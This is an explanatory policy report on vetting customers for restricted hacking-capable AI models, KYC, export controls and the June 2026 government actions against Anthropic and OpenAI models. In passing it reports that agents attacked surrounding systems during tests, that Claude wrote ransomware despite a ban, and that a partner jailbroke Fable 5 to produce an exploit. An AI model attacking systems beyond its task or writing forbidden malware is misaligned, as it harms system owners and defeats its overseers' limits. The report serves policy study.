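Organisations apply to Google's Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team, which gives existing customers an advantage. OpenAI says that buying its products doesn't guarantee access to Daybreak, but it could still favour customers at its discretion.

Published rules are arguably replacing private lobbying as the way to get access. For Red Team Access, Anthropic now lists the evidence that each kind of applicant needs. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

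These rules are much fairer than a handpicked list, but meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. The company can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An applicant who thinks the decision was wrong can only ask the same company again. Specialized Access also poses a problem for firms outside the United States. For example, a European company that tests power grids may not want the American government involved in its application.

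If providers stopped vetting users, the permissive models would have to be open to everyone, including criminals, or to no one. A more promising reform would keep the vetting but let an independent body hear appeals or set common standards. A firm that had passed once could then use the result with every provider. At present it has to apply separately to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and any of them may refuse.

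### Small defenders wait

Staged access usually begins with large organisations. Fairwind gives priority to governments, operators of essential services and major technology platforms. Small organisations, such as local clinics and private schools, get access much later, if they apply at all, even though they often install fixes late and are easy targets for unskilled attackers.

Flynn replies that securing a common platform protects millions of its users at once, so the clinic doesn't need Mythos if the makers of its operating system and patient-records software have used it. This argument is largely right for flaws in shared software, but securing the platform doesn't help with a weak password, an old server that nobody has updated or a program written by the clinic's part-time technician.

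Direct access is also getting easier. Defense Access accepts individuals and has no default limit on users. Finished products can also bring a model's results to organisations that could never run it themselves. OpenAI lets companies such as Cisco, IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into security products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. Google lets any of its cloud customers use CodeMender, its code-fixing tool, with publicly available models.

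AI companies also fund security work for organisations that can't afford it. Anthropic has given $4 million to open-source security organisations and set aside another $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Google has spent $36 million on 35 clinics that offer free hands-on help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and public utilities, or roughly $29,000 per organisation. Having someone come and install missing updates may help a small hospital more than early access to any model.

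Waiting does the most harm to small firms that could use the models well. A new testing company with excellent staff can't meet the one-year rule and may lose a year of business to established competitors. Anthropic reduces this harm by giving applicants access to a lower tier, if they qualify, while it reviews the rest of their application. But Defense Access doesn't cover break-in tests, which are the new firm's main business.

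### When an approved account does harm

Vetted users can still misuse a model, and other people can steal their accounts. The early checks were also light. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes joining Anthropic's programme in April, soon after it opened. Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use security work within a few days and warned that ransomware was still prohibited, but Claude then wrote ransomware despite the warning.

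This is one person's experience with an older model, and Anthropic has since rebuilt the programme with separate tiers and stricter requirements. But better vetting can't solve the problem this case illustrates. The approval allowed some activities and banned others, while the safeguard Anthropic had loosened apparently covered both. A ban on requests with "stated malicious intent" is similarly weak because it misses people who don't reveal their intent.

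Providers answer that approved users are few, known and monitored. Anthropic's programme requires users to accept data retention unless their organisation has an exemption, and both companies check identities and require stronger account security. Limiting the number of users per organisation also reduces the risk. If 200 organisations each had 75 approved users, and one user in 1,000 misused the model or lost control of their account each year, there would be 15 incidents a year, compared with five if each organisation had 25 users. A few incidents among known users are much easier to investigate than the same number among millions of anonymous accounts, though with a model this capable, even one could be serious.

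An honest customer's AI agent may also do something the customer never asked for. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking the ExploitGym test. OpenAI later built a trap from the hardest tasks in that test. In 56% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task, while Astra never did. Runs without safeguards exaggerate the danger in normal use, but they matter for Daybreak, whose purpose is to remove some of those safeguards.

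Checking the customer's identity doesn't prevent this kind of accident. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which addresses the problem more directly. OpenAI also advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet. In its August announcement, it strongly encouraged, but didn't require, customers to use a setting that reviews an agent's riskier actions before the agent takes them.

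## Verifying who the customer is

Access tiers work only if the provider knows who is applying. Most methods for checking this come from banking, where laws against money laundering and terrorist financing require banks to check their customers, a process known as know-your-customer (KYC).

### From the bank to the AI company

Suppose a furniture importer wants to open a business account. The bank asks for the company's name, address and registration number, compares them with official records and checks the applicant's passport. It also has to identify the company's beneficial owners, which under American rules means anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it. The bank then rates the risk and asks more questions if something looks wrong, such as unexplained money. Once the account is open, the bank monitors whether the payments fit a furniture business.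 If $2 million arrives from a scrap-metal dealer and leaves the same afternoon, the bank has to report it to the government.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes know-your-customer duties as a possible model for AI. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted some of them.

| Step at a bank | What Anthropic and OpenAI do |
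|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Ask for full details for restricted access, and for very little from most ordinary accounts |
| Verify the details | Check photo ID and business records, mainly for restricted access |
| Find the real owner | Not among their published requirements |
| Rate the risk | Yes, partly through access tiers |
| Watch activity | Yes, for nearly all accounts |
| Report suspicions to the authorities | Required for child sexual abuse material, otherwise mostly the company's choice |

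Unlike banks, which identify every customer before moving any money, AI companies let almost anyone use their products. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company only occasionally asks users for more information, such as a copy of their government ID. This is reasonable when most people want help with everyday tasks such as writing a letter.

The missing ownership check is harder to defend. Anthropic asks a business for its legal name, address and registration number, and OpenAI may also ask for proof that the applicant can act for the business. Either company may look into ownership during a review, but neither tells applicants that they must disclose it. Someone with a bad reputation could therefore apply through a company that they own but a respectable employee runs.

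Banks also send their reports to one government office, which can connect a customer's behaviour at several banks. BlueDot Impact, which explains AI safety proposals to a general audience, lists similar reports among the practices AI companies could copy. It notes that no such scheme exists. Without one, someone whom Anthropic bans for attempted hacking can start again at a rival company that has no record of them.

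### Documents and selfies

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API and gave verified ones access to more advanced models, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Anthropic has since introduced its own checks. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask users to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks.

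An individual needs a physical document, such as a passport or driving licence. Photocopies, screenshots, student cards and digital driving licences don't count. The individual may also have to take a live selfie, which connects the document to the person holding the phone, so a stolen passport alone isn't enough. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that Anthropic expects the process to take under five minutes.

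According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may also compare a business's details with registration or tax records, ask for official documents and screen the business for risk. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. This makes bans more effective, because getting a passport in another name is much harder than creating a new email address.

### One small firm's application

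A hypothetical five-person company breaks into clients' networks, with their permission, to show them what needs fixing. It registered 14 months ago, has no accreditation and has never been publicly credited with finding a flaw. It wants Red Team Access, Anthropic's tier for authorised penetration tests.

To qualify for this tier, the firm needs an Enterprise or API account. One administrator applies for everyone, from an email address on the firm's own domain. The administrator enters the firm's registration details, photographs their own ID and describes how the firm will use Claude.

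The administrator must also attest to a list of protections. Staff must sign in with a method that a fake website can't intercept, and use company accounts on company-controlled devices. The company must restrict its network's outgoing connections and carry out background checks.

Without an accreditation, the firm has to meet Anthropic's rules for smaller testers. It is 14 months old, so it meets the one-year minimum. It links to its services page and to a certification directory that lists two of its employees, then uploads a recent test report with the client's name blacked out. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

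If Anthropic approves the application, the administrator sets up a separate workspace and can add only members of the team named in the application. To use the model for client work, the firm must also get separate approval to offer a "managed service". It explains who will operate the model and what clients will get, and a company officer signs off. Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. Clients may receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but they can't prompt the model or see its raw output.

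By the end of the process, Anthropic has good evidence that the firm exists, that a real person applied for it and that two employees have relevant certificates. It may have little more than the firm's word for the background checks and much of the security. The required documents wouldn't reveal a silent investor who controls the company, or an employee with gambling debts. A criminal could also buy a two-year-old company to get past the age rule, but they would still need two certified testers and a convincing client, which are much harder to get than a passport.

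### Stolen, lent and sold accounts

Checking a customer's identity, for example with a passport, establishes who opened an account, but someone else may use it later. A thief can steal it, the owner can lend it to a friend, or a business can sell access to strangers. Customer verification should therefore also include account security and limits on resale.

Attackers can easily steal passwords with a copy of the sign-in page. Codes sent by text message have the same weakness, because a victim who types a password into the fake page will probably type the code there too. A hardware security key is a small device that proves to a website that its owner is present, without revealing the secret stored inside. It responds only to the real site's address, so the fake page receives nothing the attacker can use.

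OpenAI requires a hardware key from every individual in Daybreak, and gave existing users until October 1, 2026, to get one. It also turns off passwords, text-message codes and standard email recovery on these accounts. A user who loses all their keys and recovery codes may lose the account permanently. That is harsh, but attackers could use an easier recovery process to steal accounts.

Software often signs in with an API key, a string of characters that works like a password. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and programmers sometimes accidentally publish keys in their code. Anthropic makes organisations with Defense Access replace their keys at least every seven days. A key that is replaced weekly and stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average, compared with six months for a key replaced once a year.

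Three and a half days is still plenty of time for an agent that can take over a practice network in about five hours. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys for this tier, and it recommends a system that gives software temporary credentials instead. OpenAI also keeps a list of approved network addresses for each customer of GPT-6 Cyber, its most restricted hacking model, so a thief needs access to the customer's network as well as the key.

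These measures do little against an owner who shares access on purpose. A hardware key makes lending less convenient, but the owner can sign in for the other person. Resale is more dangerous because one verified customer can serve thousands of unverified ones. For example, a company could pass every check and then run a website that forwards strangers' requests to the model, and the provider would see only the company as its customer.

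OpenAI bans Daybreak customers from reselling access, submitting requests for outsiders or building the model into products for outsiders. Anthropic allows some defensive products if the product's customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers write their own prompts. The companies can enforce these rules only if they notice violations. Requests on unrelated subjects at all hours would reveal a large reseller, but a small reseller's requests might look like those of a busy security team.

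Many businesses use Claude through a legitimate intermediary (Amazon, Google or Microsoft) that manages their account and billing. Before such a business can apply for looser safeguards, Anthropic requires it to link its cloud account and prove that it administers the account, so Anthropic knows who the end customer is.

### Checks on buyers of computing power

People who train their own models don't need an account with OpenAI or Anthropic, but many of them rent chips from a cloud company. Microsoft and some researchers suggested that cloud companies run know-your-customer (KYC) checks before Egan and Heim published their detailed proposal in 2023.

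Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how much computation a customer has bought without looking at the customer's data. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, 10,000 chips perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Egan and Heim proposed a threshold at roughly the amount of computation used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Cloud companies would verify customers above the threshold, along with their owners, and report high-risk cases to the government. They could also cut off a dangerous customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall an exported chip.

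A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a project among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim suggest that the companies share information to catch this, although American competition law may limit what they can share.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that was broader in one respect, because its identity checks had no threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American cloud companies to verify all their foreign customers, make foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with hacking. In 2021, when the department first asked for comments on identity checks, some people replied that skilled attackers would avoid them, and many worried about the cost.

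The rule appears to have stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, lists it as proposed but not enacted, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions in January 2025. A later bill, the Cloud Security Act, is weaker. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the bill in June 2026 and that it would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. In December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was still asking the government to require screening and reporting, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026).

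Export controls have gone further. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorised remote use as a condition of some chip exports to China. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, if the buyer rents out the chips, the exporter must also verify that models trained on them won't go to undisclosed users without permission.

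Renting out computing power in other countries remained largely outside these controls. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this gap to a 2009 opinion that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces a change meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

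Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these countries. Data centres therefore have to find out who ultimately owns a customer, a check that AI companies' published requirements don't include.

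A remaining gap is that Chinese companies can still use Nvidia chips in data centres on American soil (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*).

Checks on computing customers can identify people who train models or rent machines to run them, but not people who use a chatbot. A novice who asks Claude about viruses doesn't rent chips, and the cloud company sees only Anthropic's account. A high computing threshold also misses small models, some of which Egan and Heim acknowledge already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Under the 2024 proposal, cloud companies would at least have had to identify a foreigner who rented a single machine.

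### What a verified name is worth

A science graduate who planned to poison people would pass an identity check if they had a valid passport and no criminal record. The government scientist whom the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters would also have passed one.

An identity check may reveal little about intent. Suppose 99% of honest applicants pass a photo-ID check, while half of malicious applicants fail or give up. By Bayes' rule, passing only about halves the odds that an applicant is malicious. Suppose the provider instead asks for proof of professional work, which 80% of honest professionals can supply but only 2% of malicious applicants can. Passing this check divides the odds by 40. It also stops most novices, whatever their intentions, and one in five honest professionals.

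Knowing the customer's name helps more after something has gone wrong, because it gives investigators somewhere to start. The threat of being found may also deter some people beforehand, but not those who don't care about getting caught or who are using another person's name. Criminals can forge documents, and they can pay a stranger to take the selfie and hand over the account. The more a provider's restricted models can do, the more a criminal will pay for such an account.

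### What banking shows about cost and evasion

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $274.1 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022, or about $34 per person on Earth. The American share was $40.7 billion.

American banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, but regulators didn't enforce this from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but customers also became more evasive. Some split larger sums across accounts or days, which is now a crime, and others hid behind shell companies. In January 2024, the US Treasury began requiring companies to report their real owners, but it exempted American companies in March 2025.

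This history shows that penalties make companies take KYC seriously and that criminals adapt to published thresholds. How much crime KYC prevents is much less clear, because nobody can count the people it deterred from laundering money. The evidence is too weak to justify checking every AI user, but it doesn't show that the checks are useless.

AI companies could spend far less than banks on verifying customers by checking only those who want restricted capabilities. If a photo-ID check cost $2, checking ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users once would cost $1.8 billion. Reviewing 20,000 organisations at $200 each would cost $4 million. Egan and Heim similarly argue that few cloud computing customers would reach the threshold for checks and that cloud companies can easily afford the work. The savings disappear if the models open to everyone become dangerous enough to require checks too.

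An AI provider can learn more from monitoring its customers than a bank can, because a prompt often shows what the customer is trying to do, while a payment shows little more than an amount and two names. The provider can therefore catch some misuse even if the name on the account is false.

### Privacy and people without the right papers

Many people have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee may want advice about reporting fraud at work, and a dissident may fear their government. BlueDot Impact points out that people also use AI as a therapist or close friend, so linking conversations to a verified identity could expose very personal information. It adds that such conversations rarely need a model with dangerous capabilities. This is a strong argument for letting people use everyday models without ID, but it doesn't help a security researcher who needs a restricted model and has reason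 to fear their government.

Anthropic tries to limit the privacy risk by having an outside company, Persona, store customers' IDs and selfies. Anthropic's staff can look at them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic says it doesn't train models on this data and shares it with others only when the law requires it. Persona still holds a collection of IDs and selfies that would be valuable to thieves.

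Anthropic's age check is less intrusive. *Age assurance on Claude* explains that an outside company, Yoti, checks whether a user is at least 18, deletes the images and tells Anthropic only whether the user passed. A similar system could confirm that an applicant is a real person without revealing their name to the AI company. But investigators would have no name after an attack unless the outside company kept its records, which would bring back much of the privacy risk.

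Strict checks also exclude honest people. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity, and others have documents that a system can't match to their account. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer describes failing verification because their Taiwanese ID was in Chinese and their account name was in English. They changed the account to match their passport but couldn't try again.

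This is one person's account, but OpenAI confirms that nobody can manually override a verification result and that it won't give details about individual decisions. People who fail keep the access they already have, so an ordinary user may lose nothing, but a developer who needs a restricted model for work could lose a contract because of a spelling mismatch. Having a person review such cases would cost more and give forgers a chance to talk their way through, but it seems affordable because so few people apply for restricted models.

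## Government rules on who may use a model

AI companies mostly decide whom to verify and which models to hold back, but a government can overrule them. It can review a model before release, order the provider to deny certain people access, or require the provider to maintain safeguards for everyone. These powers can be hard to separate, because a company may accept a voluntary review to avoid a compulsory order. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to limit a third model, although reviews were officially voluntary.

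### The executive order of June 2

In early May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. Officials were worried about hacking. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer misidentifies as Mythos 5, a later model released in June.

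Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help select.

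Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the first outside customers get the model, not before public release as news reports often say, so the public could wait considerably longer. The order's test covers only hacking, although the leading developers also have thresholds for biological weapons.

The order's section on releases does not authorise mandatory licensing. But it does not remove powers that agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

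### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. On June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the company needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

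The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. American export rules treat citizens and lawful permanent residents as American and nearly everyone else as foreign. Suppose two students, one a permanent resident and the other on a student visa, share a flat and an internet connection in Boston, and both pay with American bank cards. Anthropic could serve the first student but not the second, and it could not tell from their accounts which was which.

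Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

In a second letter, dated June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list, and to foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and kept the restrictions on Fable 5, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. The government knew who would be using it, whereas almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

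On June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again on July 1, after being unavailable for about six times as long as it had been on sale.

As concessions, Anthropic had trained its new classifier to block the technique that worried the government. It had also promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for government tests. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick publicly said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but it is unclear from his statement which of these changes mattered.

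### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, the same day as Lutnick's second letter. The company said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government the model's capabilities and was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. About 20 customers had approval at first.

OpenAI described its position as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026). No order required it to wait, but the officials' request was hard to refuse because two weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic, its main rival, to withdraw its best products overnight. OpenAI complied but argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

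The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran more tests, and the Commerce Department approved a public launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*. The public release began on July 9 (Quartz, 2026). The 13-day delay was shorter than several of AI companies' self-imposed delays. The lack of published criteria was a bigger problem than the delay, because neither OpenAI nor its customers could know in advance what standard the model had to meet. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that political appointees were deciding company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

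### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the administration's account, as told by Sacks. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He also said the technique made a cyber weapon usable, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

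The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and much smaller model.

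Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outside experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. He added that if the aim was to beat China, the order was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes another researcher who had reviewed the findings as saying that Amazon's team had asked the questions any normal defender would ask.

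The demonstrated technique added almost nothing to what people could already do with available tools. The best argument for the government's position is that a method that exposed simple flaws might have exposed serious ones with more work. Three days was too short to rule out a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards, which would have been far more dangerous than a failure of Haiku's because Fable 5 was built on the same model as Mythos 5.

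That possibility might have justified an urgent demand for a fix, but it is a much weaker reason to bar people by nationality. An American criminal could use the same jailbreak, and the ban would deprive a Canadian hospital's security team of a useful tool. Anthropic also says CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong, which makes the original alarm harder to defend.

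Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon (S&P Global, 2026). Other agencies had not formally reviewed the order, and Kessler said the law didn't require them to.

A longer review before release might not have prevented the dispute. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Reviewers can catch a model that is plainly too dangerous, but they can't try everything that millions of users will, so a government also needs a way to respond to problems found after release, preferably one less drastic than a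 ban.

### A tool made for chips

Export controls on chips apply to physical goods that cross a border. BIS publishes performance limits, and a company that wants to ship a faster chip to China must apply for a licence. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it a private "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to stop sales of Nvidia chips to China, so the form of the June 12 order was familiar.

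The letter's content was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under that act lets BIS require a licence when goods or technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick applied these powers to foreigners from every country, including close allies, and to people who never received a copy of the model.

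The central legal problem with applying export controls to Fable 5 is that users don't receive a copy of the model. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, a "deemed export". But the technology has to be released to the person, and someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that in 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said potential access to technology was not a release. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also treated the remote use of software as outside export controls.

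In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls. Its supporters evidently thought existing law didn't already do so. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter to Lutnick published by Rep. Liccardo's office, described the Anthropic order as a significant new use of export powers.

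The government could reply that access may eventually give away part of the technology, because someone who asks a model enough questions can train another model on the answers, a process known as distillation. It could also argue that individual answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to build controlled hacking tools. Rozenshtein considers this second argument plausible. But it applies much better to a working exploit than to a recipe or a translated contract, and Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, not particular answers.

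Under the published rules, the government's case for restricting access looks reasonably strong for employees who handle the weights but weak for ordinary customers. It would be stronger if Congress passed the remote-access bill.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On June 23, it sued in federal court in Washington, DC, and asked a judge to cancel the order. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

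Legion argued that the order exceeded the powers Congress had granted in the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", like books or films, which a separate sanctions law protects from government restrictions. If a court accepted the second argument broadly, the ruling could also limit well-designed rules against sharing dangerous answers with foreign adversaries.

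The government lifted the order a week after Legion sued. Courts usually dismiss a case once the challenged order is no longer in force, but they sometimes let it continue if the government could easily reimpose it. That seems possible here, since Kessler told Congress that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if companies didn't follow the June executive order.

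Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating. That is probably good advice for a company losing sales every day, but if every affected developer settles, no court will decide whether the government has this power.

### A review framework that the public can't read

By early August, the White House had completed the review framework that the June order called for. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies attended a White House meeting on August 4 and agreed to take part, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the administration decided not to publish the framework and that only participating companies would receive the details.

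Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to score well or badly on a published hacking test. There seems to be less reason to keep secret the rules on which models qualify, how long a review takes and who chooses the trusted partners. Smaller developers objected because a company outside the process can't prepare for requirements it hasn't seen. The plan also exempted lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

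The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. One of Conner's questions was whether developers in the process could still share models with foreign governments. That matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests many of the same models.

### What the law requires of providers

The June restrictions limited who could use particular models, whereas the main AI laws in Europe, China and the American states give providers continuing duties. Of these laws, only China's require users to prove who they are.

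| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties concerning misuse | Identity checks on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | For the most capable models: test them, including by attacking them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | No |
| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents | No |
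| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | No |
| China, rules on generative AI and "deep synthesis" | In force since 2023 | Prevent illegal content, restrict or cut off users who break the law, report them | Yes, for example by phone number |

Among Western laws, the EU's AI Act imposes the strictest duties. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the provider must then assess and reduce the risk. The Act doesn't prescribe refusals or classifiers, but a voluntary code of practice suggests methods such as filtering requests and answers or releasing a model to vetted users first.

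The European Commission can also evaluate a model and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that ignores such an order risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is the closest equivalent to the one Lutnick used, but it comes from a published law, applies to every provider and doesn't depend on the user's nationality.

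California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and those that don't can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum strength for safeguards, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For hacking, it covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which an amateur directs an agent with hundreds of prompts may therefore fall outside the definition, even if the agent does nearly all the technical work.

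New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature and the governor later agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

In China, companies that offer AI services to the public must verify users' identities, usually through a phone number linked to an official ID. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. These rules let the state trace people who misuse a hosted model, but also people who ask politically sensitive questions. Banned content includes calls to subvert state power. The rules don't apply to someone abroad who downloads a Chinese model and runs it privately.

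American law came closest to requiring an identity check in June. If the order had stayed in force, Anthropic would have had to find out its users' nationality or obtain licences before reopening Fable 5. HSF Kramer reports that the company changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably for this reason.

### Amodei's proposals and their critics

Two days before the June 12 order, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other risks, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models that the tests showed to be unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic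 repeated its support for this power in the statement announcing its shutdown, but objected that the order had not come from a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law. They include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day version of this wait on itself. Parekh describes the plan as a federal floor, which would leave states free to set stricter rules.

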